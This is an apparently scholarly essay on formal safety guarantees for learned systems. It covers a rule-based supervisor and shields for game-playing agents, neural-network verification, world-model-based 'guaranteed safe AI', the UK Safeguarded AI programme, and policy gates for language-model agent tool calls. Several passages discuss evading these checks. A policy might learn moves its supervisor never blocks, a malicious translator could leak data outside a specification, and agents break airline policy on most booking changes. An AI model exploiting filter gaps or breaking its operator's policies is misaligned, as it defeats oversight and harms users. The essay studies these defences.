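The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule normally holds but an exception or a stronger rule can override it. This logic handles conflicting rules better than the classical systems proposed for hospital robots. If the rules both require and forbid an action, SPINdle derives neither conclusion, so a contradiction doesn't make every action permissible. But the hospital robots needed a proof that an action was permissible, whereas the supervisor allows any action it can't prove forbidden. If a relevant fact is missing, the supervisor will usually allow the action.

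When every available move breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each move by assuming the player is obliged to make it, then subtracting the number of rules this defeats from the number that apply. It recommends the highest-scoring move and leaves ties to the policy. The score depends on how many rules a move breaks, not how serious they are, so splitting one norm into two could change the recommendation.

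This procedure can also handle duties that arise from a breach, like the surgeon's duty not to mislead his patient. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, added the rule that if the player does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When they applied it to a recorded position with one scared ghost beside the player and another around a corner, the supervisor recommended only standing still.

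### Why the supervised player still ate ghosts

The 2022 tests ran 1,000 games under each condition, with a player trained on 250 games.

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Hungry, no eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 90.5% | 1,208 | 67 |
| Safe, no eating ghosts | 91.4% | 1,217 | 20 |
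| Hungry, no eating blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, about 790 orange |
| Hungry, no eating ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The supervisor prevented more than 97% of the hungry policy's violations and hardly affected how often the policy won. The policy's average score fell by about 400 points, roughly 340 of them because it ate fewer ghosts.

An earlier team's player, trained to avoid eating ghosts, did about as well without any proof as the two supervised policies tested by Neufeld and colleagues. It ate 0.03 ghosts a game over 100 games, compared with 0.043 and 0.02 for the supervised policies. Three ghosts are too few to show which method is better. The supervisor's clearer advantage is that it records every position in which no move complied, so Neufeld's team could find out why violations remained.

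In nearly all the recorded cases, the player was stuck between two scared ghosts. For example, the player might be on square 3 of a corridor, with a power pellet on square 4 and ghosts on squares 2 and 7. The ghosts aren't scared yet, so no norm forbids moving to square 4. The player moves there and eats the pellet, which scares the ghosts, while they move to squares 3 and 6. Moving back would now mean eating the ghost on square 3, staying put may let that ghost walk into the player, and moving forward to square 5 may bring the player into contact with the other ghost. Every option counts as a violation, although the player has broken no norm until now.

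Neufeld and colleagues prove by hand that a player forbidden to eat ghosts can be trapped only between two ghosts where there are two exits, or by one ghost in a dead end. They argue that two ghosts can't block three exits. That is true in corridors one square wide, but under the supervisor's definition of range, a ghost diagonally next to the player threatens two neighboring squares. If the maze has an open area two squares across, a ghost beside the player and another at a diagonal could block three exits and rule out standing still. The team didn't find such a case in its records.

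The player can also eat a ghost without breaking any encoded norm. If the player and an ordinary ghost enter a power pellet's square together, the game first makes the ghost scared and then determines who eats whom. When the supervisor checks the move, it correctly labels the ghost as not scared, so no prohibition applies. The supervisor's rules left out this detail of the game, much as CompCert's processor model left out the 16-bit limit.

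After finding these cases, the team added a norm against entering the dangerous squares when a ghost is near. When only eating blue ghosts was forbidden, the player then ate none in 100 games, compared with one before. Forbidding power pellets also eliminated violations, but the player won only 13.9% of its games. It had learned its policy without this norm, so it kept trying to go through squares the supervisor had forbidden. Its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and it could keep doing so until a ghost caught it.

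### Looking ahead with a shield

The supervisor checks one move at a time and cannot plan ahead, which Neufeld and colleagues list as one of its shortcomings. A shield avoids this problem by working out in advance which actions leave a safe way to continue.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, illustrates this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether the valve is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program controls the valve with the goal of saving energy.

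A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the program open the valve at 97 litres, because the level could then reach 99 at most. But a second later, leaving the valve open might bring the level to 101, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at up to 2 litres a second could raise the level from 93 to 99.

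The method finds such limits by treating control as a game between the system and its environment. The environment may do anything the world model allows, and the system loses if a norm is broken. The computer first marks the states where a norm has been broken. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the "winning region", and the shield permits an action only if that action is certain to keep the system inside the region. Pek and colleagues' safety layer for cars applies a similar idea by requiring a fallback manoeuvre for every move.

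The world model can leave out details such as how much energy the heater uses or how likely each rate of flow is, but it must allow for everything the real tank can do. Suppose the inflow can actually reach 3 litres a second. The program opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and three seconds later the tank may hold 102. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a higher maximum, but if they assume 5 litres a second, the program can't open the valve above 84 litres.

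The proof shows that, with the shield in place, a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the model excludes. The method counts such an event as a win for the system, since the system only has to cope with environments that fit the model, so once the shield detects one, it permits every action from then on. The theorem still holds, but this is an odd way for a safety device to fail, and an engineer would want to add an alarm.

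### What holds for every policy

Each filter has a conditional guarantee. The supervisor's procedure returns either an empty list or a list of actions that break no encoded norm, given the propositions it receives. A shield ensures that no sequence of permitted actions breaks the specification, provided the labels are correct and the environment behaves as the model allows. Neither guarantee depends on what the policy learned, so both hold for a badly trained policy as well as a good one.

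The best argument for the design is that a team can retrain the player every week without redoing the proof. A shield can also protect the learner during training, when it tries many actions more or less at random. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

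The norms can also change without retraining. Neufeld's team let the player eat orange ghosts by deleting a single rule. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* describes an alternative supervisor for the same game that uses a different reasoner.

The main alternative is to train the norms into the policy. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) does this by penalising violations during learning. A policy trained this way can plan around traps, which the supervisor can't do. But according to an AIhub article about a successor to this method, the original has to retrain the policy whenever the norms change, and doesn't guarantee that the best policy minimises violations.

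The policy still affects how often a filter's assumptions fail or how often the game leaves it no compliant action. The hungry player ate no ghosts in the 100 supervised games of the 2021 tests, but 43 in the 1,000 games reported a year later. At the later rate, the chance of eating no ghosts in 100 games would be a few percent at most. The longer training may have led the player into more traps, although the norm was the same.

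Neufeld and colleagues suspected something similar when they tried a norm that allows the player to eat ghosts freely after its first violation. They counted 55 violations in 1,000 games and suggested that the extra reward had taught the player to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. A rise from 43 ghosts to 55 violations could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible. A player that kept learning could also discover that entering a power pellet's square together with a ghost earns 200 points and that the supervisor never blocks the move. P(A fails) in the bound from the hotel example therefore depends on what the player has learned as well as on the environment, and the makers would need to measure it again after retraining.

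Without the supervisor, the hungry policy would go back to eating nearly two ghosts a game, so some critics object that a proof about the supervisor is about the wrong thing. The objection matters less if the supervisor is always on and controls every action, as it does in the game. Developers of language-model agents rely on the same condition when they check each request an agent makes to other software.

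### What the labels leave out

A filter can enforce only norms that its labels can express. The Pac-Man supervisor receives the positions of the player and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and which moves are available. To enforce a norm against chasing a scared ghost, somebody would have to add a record of earlier moves, as the team did for the norm that depends on past violations.

Broad norms have to be reduced to these labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the player has a duty to be benevolent at all times. Under the rules, it isn't benevolent if it eats a person, and further rules define what counts as eating a ghost. The player could corner a frightened ghost for the rest of the game and still satisfy this duty. A proof that the player is "benevolent" would be correct, but people who read only that word would expect much more of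 the player.

In these experiments the labels are also almost always accurate, because they come from the game itself. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' shields supervises a program that plays Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The program sees only images of the screen, but the shield reads the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine has gauges for depth and oxygen, but it would probably need a learned component to count divers in murky water, as cars do to detect pedestrians. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex applications, their supervisor would depend on how accurately the agent perceives the relevant features of its environment.

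### Shields with wrong or learned models

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about what to do when nobody has a correct world model.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) deals with assumptions that fail during use. One of its examples is a mine pump that must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield's behavior is undefined.

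Their system monitors the assumptions and pauses the agent when one fails. It then looks for a weaker set of assumptions that fits what happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield could satisfy the norms under the weaker assumptions, it weakens the norms as well. It would have to do this in the mine, because no pump can be both on and off. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect logical compliance in their tests, but compliance is easier for a system that relaxes the norms it can't meet. People can at least read the changes. The mine's operators should decide in advance whether flooding or an explosion is the worse risk.

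For a simulated world, software can produce the model automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates one from small grid environments, so users don't have to write or even read it. This avoids the mistakes of hand-written models, but it works because the environment is itself a program, so it can't be done for a real mine.

Another approach is to learn the model from experience. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system improves the model using the agent's experience during training and periodically rebuilds the shield from it. Over 21 configurations with 100 runs each, the shields made exploration considerably safer. The estimates improved most slowly in an aircraft environment, where the adaptive method also earned slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk. *Adaptive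 Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead proves safety for a model with unknown parameters. The shield estimates these parameters while the agent runs and tracks how much of a fixed "safety budget" remains.

A guarantee based on a learned model must state how confident one is in it. Suppose a warehouse robot has crossed a stretch of floor 100 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, and a shield that relied on this estimate would let the robot cross any number of times. But if the true chance were 3% on each crossing, the robot would still make 100 safe crossings in a row about 5% of the time.

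Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a range for each unknown probability and build a shield that is safe for the worst values in the range. At 95% confidence, the robot's shield would have to allow for a 3% chance of slipping. If the warehouse accepted only 1%, the robot would need about 300 safe crossings before the shield let it through. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe throughout the range, and their experiments show that a shield built on simple estimates can violate its safety limit.

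The guarantee can fail in two ways. There is up to a 5% chance that the true value lies outside the range, and if it lies inside, up to a 1% chance of a slip. The total is at most 6%, by the same addition as for the hotel robot. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also assume that someone has records of earlier runs or a simulator, and a range computed from a simulator describes the simulator's floor rather than the real one. More data narrows the range but doesn't add a missing label. If the records don't distinguish wet floor from dry, 300 dry crossings would lead the shield to let the robot onto a wet floor.

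## Proofs about trained networks and about general AI systems

The guarantees for the Pac-Man filters hold for every policy, whether or not it is well trained. This saves engineers a lot of work, but it also invites an objection. A learned system's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a proof about a filter or a rule base leaves them out. If a company replaced a well-behaved network with one trained to do as much damage as its filter allows, the proof would still be valid. The proof therefore gives no information about which network is running, so it seems to verify the wrong object.

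The objection is most serious for broad norms. A filter blocks the actions its labels identify, and the network chooses among the rest. The proof in the hotel example bounded the chance that the robot breaks N, but in a learned system, the chance that the machine obeys N and still does harm depends largely on the weights. A capable network may also reach an unwanted result in ways that nobody listed, as Jilk warned about rules against killing.

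Jilk's component with provably good intentions illustrates the same problem. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues more generally that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to machines deployed in the world. Dickson adds that, in practice, someone who uses a chatbot over the internet and has a valid proof that it is harmless still has no way to know that they are talking to the system the proof describes.

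### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The most direct approach is to prove a property of the trained weights. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its very large table of advice. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

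In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a tool that proves statements about all the inputs in a given range. They used it to prove that 42 of the 45 networks don't advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers every combination of input values in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of dead ahead and flying in nearly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are fast.

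Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A very small network shows how a proof can work. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, and the other outputs −x when x is negative. The network outputs their sum, and the property to prove is that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron outputs at most 1, so a quick bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

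An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so splitting on all of them would produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delayed each split as long as possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition still uses these networks, in 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

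These proofs answer the objection because they are about the weights that produce the advice. Anyone who retrains a network has to prove the property again. The proofs establish less about the aircraft. Each one concerns a single advisory, and whether the advice prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards and on whether the sensors supply correct values for the network's five inputs.

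### Pixels and sentences

A pilot would recognize each of the five inputs, so someone could write the norm as ranges of distance, angle and speed. A camera image consists of thousands of brightness values, none of which means anything by itself. Nobody has a formal specification for recognizing objects in images, such as pedestrians in a car's path, so there is nothing to prove a network's behavior against. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, discusses this problem.

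Researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves proofs of this kind for German traffic signs, with three images for each of three networks and five sizes of change, the largest being 15 steps of brightness. One of those networks classifies about 96% of German test signs correctly, but only about 82% of Chinese ones. A robustness proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle or with a branch in front of it, because the two images differ far more than the proof allows.

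Proving even this limited property takes a lot of computation. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a set of problems based on networks trained specifically to make their robustness easy to prove. The table shows the results for one type of network on two collections of small photographs. The allowed change is a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Image collection and allowed change | Correct on original images | Correct and proved robust |
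|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and ordinary networks classify well over 90% of its images correctly. At the larger allowed change, a network trained for provability misclassifies more than 40% of images. A manufacturer would have to give up a lot of ordinary accuracy to get a proof about changes that most people would barely notice.

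One set of problems for text is based on an actual norm. Ladner and colleagues report that recent European legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. The researchers who proposed the problems collected sentences that ask this question and produced variants of each with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. Another trained model turned each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. For each sentence, the researchers drew the smallest box that contains the points for its variants. The task is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as this kind of question.

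A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but the norm applies to sentences. A user's phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, and the box may also contain points that correspond to a different question. The grounding depends on the model that turns sentences into points, and the proof doesn't cover that model. The verified network has about 4,000 weights and only recognizes the question. A different, much larger network would have to answer it honestly.

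Meaningful inputs can sometimes be recovered. In another set of problems, a trained generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, and the property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the true distance. This property is much closer to what a driver would want than local robustness is. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so if the generator never learned to draw a vehicle in fog, the guarantee doesn't extend to fog.

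### How large a network can be

The yearly competition shows what researchers now try to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems in total.

The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its 18 problems range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. The organizers set these problems, and including a network doesn't mean that any tool proved much about it. The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. One set includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs and a special structure that suits fast algorithms.

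Kaulen's robust image classifiers provide better evidence about what is feasible. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and timed out on about 5% of them. For one network, it timed out on 14%. So tools can settle most questions of this kind about small-image classifiers trained with verification in mind.

Proofs about language models are much further away. These models use an architecture called a transformer, which is hard to verify. One set of verification problems uses two transformers that classify small images. To make verification easier, they were given only two or three layers, and one standard component was replaced with a simpler one. Each has fewer than 80,000 weights and classifies about 60% of its images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than two million times as many. Even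 for these small transformers, the property to be proved is only local robustness. If a tool could handle a network the size of GPT-3, someone would still first have to write "doesn't help with fraud" as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

The recent version 2.0 of the competition's specification language can now express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. A bank could use it to state the norm that two loan applicants who differ only in sex must get the same decision. As with ACAS Xu, this works because a loan form has a modest number of fields with known meanings.

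Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of the main advocates of provable safety, suggests a way around the size limit in a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*. A program studies a trained network and writes Python code that performs the same task. A proof in Dafny, a formal verification language, then establishes that the code is correct. In his example, which he calls a toy, the network had learned to add numbers, and the proof covers all numbers rather than only those in the training data.

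If the company replaces the network with the code, the proof applies to the system it deploys. If it keeps the network, someone also has to prove that the code and the network always give the same output. Addition also has an exact definition to prove the code against, unlike most tasks for which people need large networks.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Many verifiers model a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but real processors round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network performs millions of additions, and different chips and software libraries do them in different orders.

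Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding errors can invalidate a proof in practice. They found images that changed a network's answer although a verifier had proved that no such images existed. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, but the computer rounded numbers when it ran the network.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample that came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score as correct. As of 2026, the organizers run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software and check the result with no tolerance. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against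 a tool that claimed a proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't settle borderline cases, because the reference run also rounds. One of the competing tools, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require a margin, for example by proving that the right advisory beats the others by more than any possible rounding error. The problem therefore seems manageable, as long as engineers remember to account for rounding and know which hardware will run the network.

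The verifiers may also contain bugs. The competition requires a tool to produce a counterexample when it claims that a property fails, but requires no evidence when it claims that a property holds. The organizers generally accept the latter claim unless another tool refutes it. To discourage careless claims, they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include problems with known answers or with counterexamples hidden from the usual searches. The developers of vibecheck, the tool in second place, had an AI system write it over two months. It may be sound, but a claim from such a tool is weaker evidence than a proof that a small, independent program has checked step by step.

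### Checking the output against a model of the world

Another answer to the objection is to check the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this approach for AI systems in general. It combines a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that model or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

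The world model makes it possible to verify outcomes. Without one, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, we can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, as with the advisories from ACAS Xu. They want the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. The verifier can give a probabilistic guarantee, for instance that the chance of a harmful outcome is below some threshold, which the public should ideally help set.

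In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the new program do the same as the old one and contain none of a list of security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A user could then accept a translation only if it comes with a proof. The language model might be badly trained or even malicious, but any translation that passes still does what the original did.

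As with other machine-checked proofs, users need to trust only a small checking program (a few hundred lines of code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues), not the system that wrote the translation and found the proof. The approach answers the "wrong object" objection if people use only those network outputs that have passed the check, because the proof is about the thing they use. The proof still covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification leaves out timing, a malicious translator could make the program leak a password through small differences in response time.

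The requirements grow quickly outside software. In another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its world model covers the human body and the outside factors that contribute to disease. They accept that people can't write such models entirely by hand. They suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, or that a system could learn many candidate models from data and track how likely each one is. They regard a trained simulator that nobody can inspect as one of the weakest options.

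Specifications can also be learned, but a learned specification may diverge from what people meant once a capable system optimizes for it. Drawing on Seshia's work, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing specifications for the whole system when its parts have none. For example, a team could require that a car as a whole hit nobody.

### Can anyone model people and cells?

Dickson doubts that adequate world models are possible in the near future for the threats that matter most. One such threat is the use of a DNA synthesis machine to build a virus. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

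A simulation also has to start from accurate data. By 2024, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly complains that the demand for such data is like asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

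Society may be even harder to model. A false claim in a chatbot's answer could end up in a private email or a political speech, and Dickson asks whose minds one would have to model to determine whether it misleads anyone. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if it has the wrong caption.

Dickson also gives a practical example, the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check its landing software for faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, a valuable improvement but far from a guarantee of success.

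One reply is that the guarantee in the DNA example is too broad. A commenter on the essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower guarantees, such as that a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no model of the body. This is a sensible project, but it changes the norm from "makes nothing harmful" to "makes nothing on the list", and a newly designed virus wouldn't be on the list.

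Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and a property is proved for n steps, the property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that acts once a day for a year, an ε of 1 in 1,000 gives a guarantee of only about 69%. A 99% guarantee requires an ε of about 1 in 36,000.

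The formula is correct, but it requires a value for ε. Supporting a figure of 1 in 36,000 with 95% confidence from daily records alone would take about 300 years without an error. A factory could shorten this by pooling records from thousands of identical pumps. We have no identical societies whose records we could pool, and our own society's behavior may change once people start using the system.

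Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing everything they might do, rather than by predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case. Suppose a care robot's model allows a person to step in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot can stop in half a second, it can make sure it has stopped before they touch by braking whenever the person comes within 1 metre plus its own stopping distance. Pek and colleagues' safety layer for cars treats other drivers in much the same way.

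The method works when a system has an option that is safe whatever people do, as when a robot can stand still. If a chatbot were modeled with readers who may do anything with an answer, nearly every useful answer would be ruled out, because somebody could misuse almost any of them. The developers could exclude unlikely readers from the model, but they would then rely on a claim about people that someone has to check.

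Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that if an AI system can reliably carry out the complicated plans involved in the most worrying scenarios, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. I don't think this shows that the models they need for a proof are possible. An accurate model might exist only in the weights of the dangerous system, where nobody could audit it, and causing great harm may take less knowledge than proving that a system won't cause it.

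Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but it doesn't show that the resulting probability is accurate.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has written with Tegmark on provably safe systems, argued that the laws of physics relevant to everyday life are completely known and that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Another participant replied that people still rely on observation to connect basic physics to something as familiar as freezing water. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this objection in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

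Omohundro's own goal is narrower. He wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, and he expects AI systems to make the necessary proofs easy to produce. One commenter agrees that we can realistically prove a program safe from attack, but not that we can prove it harmless to other systems. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server. To rule this out, the prover would need to know every way other systems can break. So the modelling problem arises even when everything involved is software.

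### Where the British programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple and run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

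The plan has changed considerably since then. ARIA stopped a call for teams to develop specialized machine learning for the programme because, it said in an interview published in November 2025, it expected ordinary progress in AI to soon supply many of the abilities those teams were meant to develop (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical settings, although the first-round projects continue. One is building models of pharmaceutical supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

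In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid AI progress also disproved the old plan's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can run a dangerous model without one.

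ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged, and neither reason is an admission that the critics were right about world models. But the programme has moved its applications to the field where models and specifications are easiest to obtain. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter. The proofs showed that those components resist certain intrusions, but not that the helicopter wouldn't crash.

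The revised plan also discusses two of the critics' difficulties. It says that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, people must examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully. It also treats as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in front of them "and not some other system". For scientific models of things whose causes are uncertain, such as epidemics or the economy, it suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which is close to what Smith said all program proofs establish.

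ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The projects range from protecting code on millions of Android phones to containing AI agents. A proof about a container does not cover the agent's weights, but if the norm is only that the agent stays inside, the container is the right thing to verify.

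## Language-model agents bound by checked company policies

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to call, for example to look up or cancel a booking. Companies that use such agents for customer service usually write their policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, but it often doesn't. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. About two-thirds of the agent's tool calls to change a booking broke the airline's written policy.

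Several teams now translate the company's written policy into formal rules and check tool calls against them before the calls take effect. This check is an action filter, like the Pac-Man supervisor, except that a language model usually writes the rules too.

### One cancellation rule, from prose to verdict

Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a ticket for a refund. Under the benchmark's airline policy, the agent can cancel a booking if at least one of four things is true: the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Other clauses forbid cancellation once the passenger has flown any part of the trip and require an explicit "yes" from the passenger before any change.

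NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, turns the clause about the four grounds into a rule like this:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause and picks a condition for blocking a call from a list that a person has prepared. Here it picks "cancellation ineligible" and attaches it to the tool that cancels bookings. The compiler runs this step five times.
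3. A program checks the candidate rules for structural defects and keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
4. The rule goes into the gate, the filter that checks calls, together with the sentence it came from.

The clause lists four grounds on which the agent *can* cancel, and the rule blocks cancellation on any other ground. The rule is correct only if the list is complete, which seems clear here but wouldn't be in every policy.

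Suppose the passenger bought an economy ticket three days ago without insurance. The agent looks up the booking, and the gate records the relevant facts from the tool's reply. The passenger confirms, and the agent calls the cancellation tool. None of the four grounds holds, so the gate blocks the call and returns an error that includes the clause. If the passenger had booked 23 hours ago, the gate would have let the same call through. The gate takes facts only from tool replies and the passenger's messages, so a manipulated agent can't get a call approved by claiming that the passenger has insurance.

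Missing facts are more of a problem. Yu and colleagues note that if the gate lacks the fact that would trigger a prohibition, it lets the call through, so an agent might succeed in cancelling a booking it never looked up. A rule requiring something, such as the passenger's "yes", is safer because the gate blocks the call until it has that fact. When the team tried the gate with a second language model, the gate let through only two violations. In both, the agent had skipped a required lookup that the gate had no rule to enforce.

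### What the formal checks establish

NOMOS checks the airline's policy by comparing the names of tools, arguments and conditions to find rules that can't work. It doesn't prove a theorem about the policy. In the retail part of the benchmark, for example, agents must identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two tools that identify customers, so no agent could have used any tool. The program removed those two tools from the rule.

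Such defects are common. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. In a separate test with the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. But the checks cover only one rule at a time, so two rules that each block the tool the other needs would still pass.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language Amazon released for writing access rules. A program checks the translation for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules with no effect. A language model then judges whether the rules match the original text.

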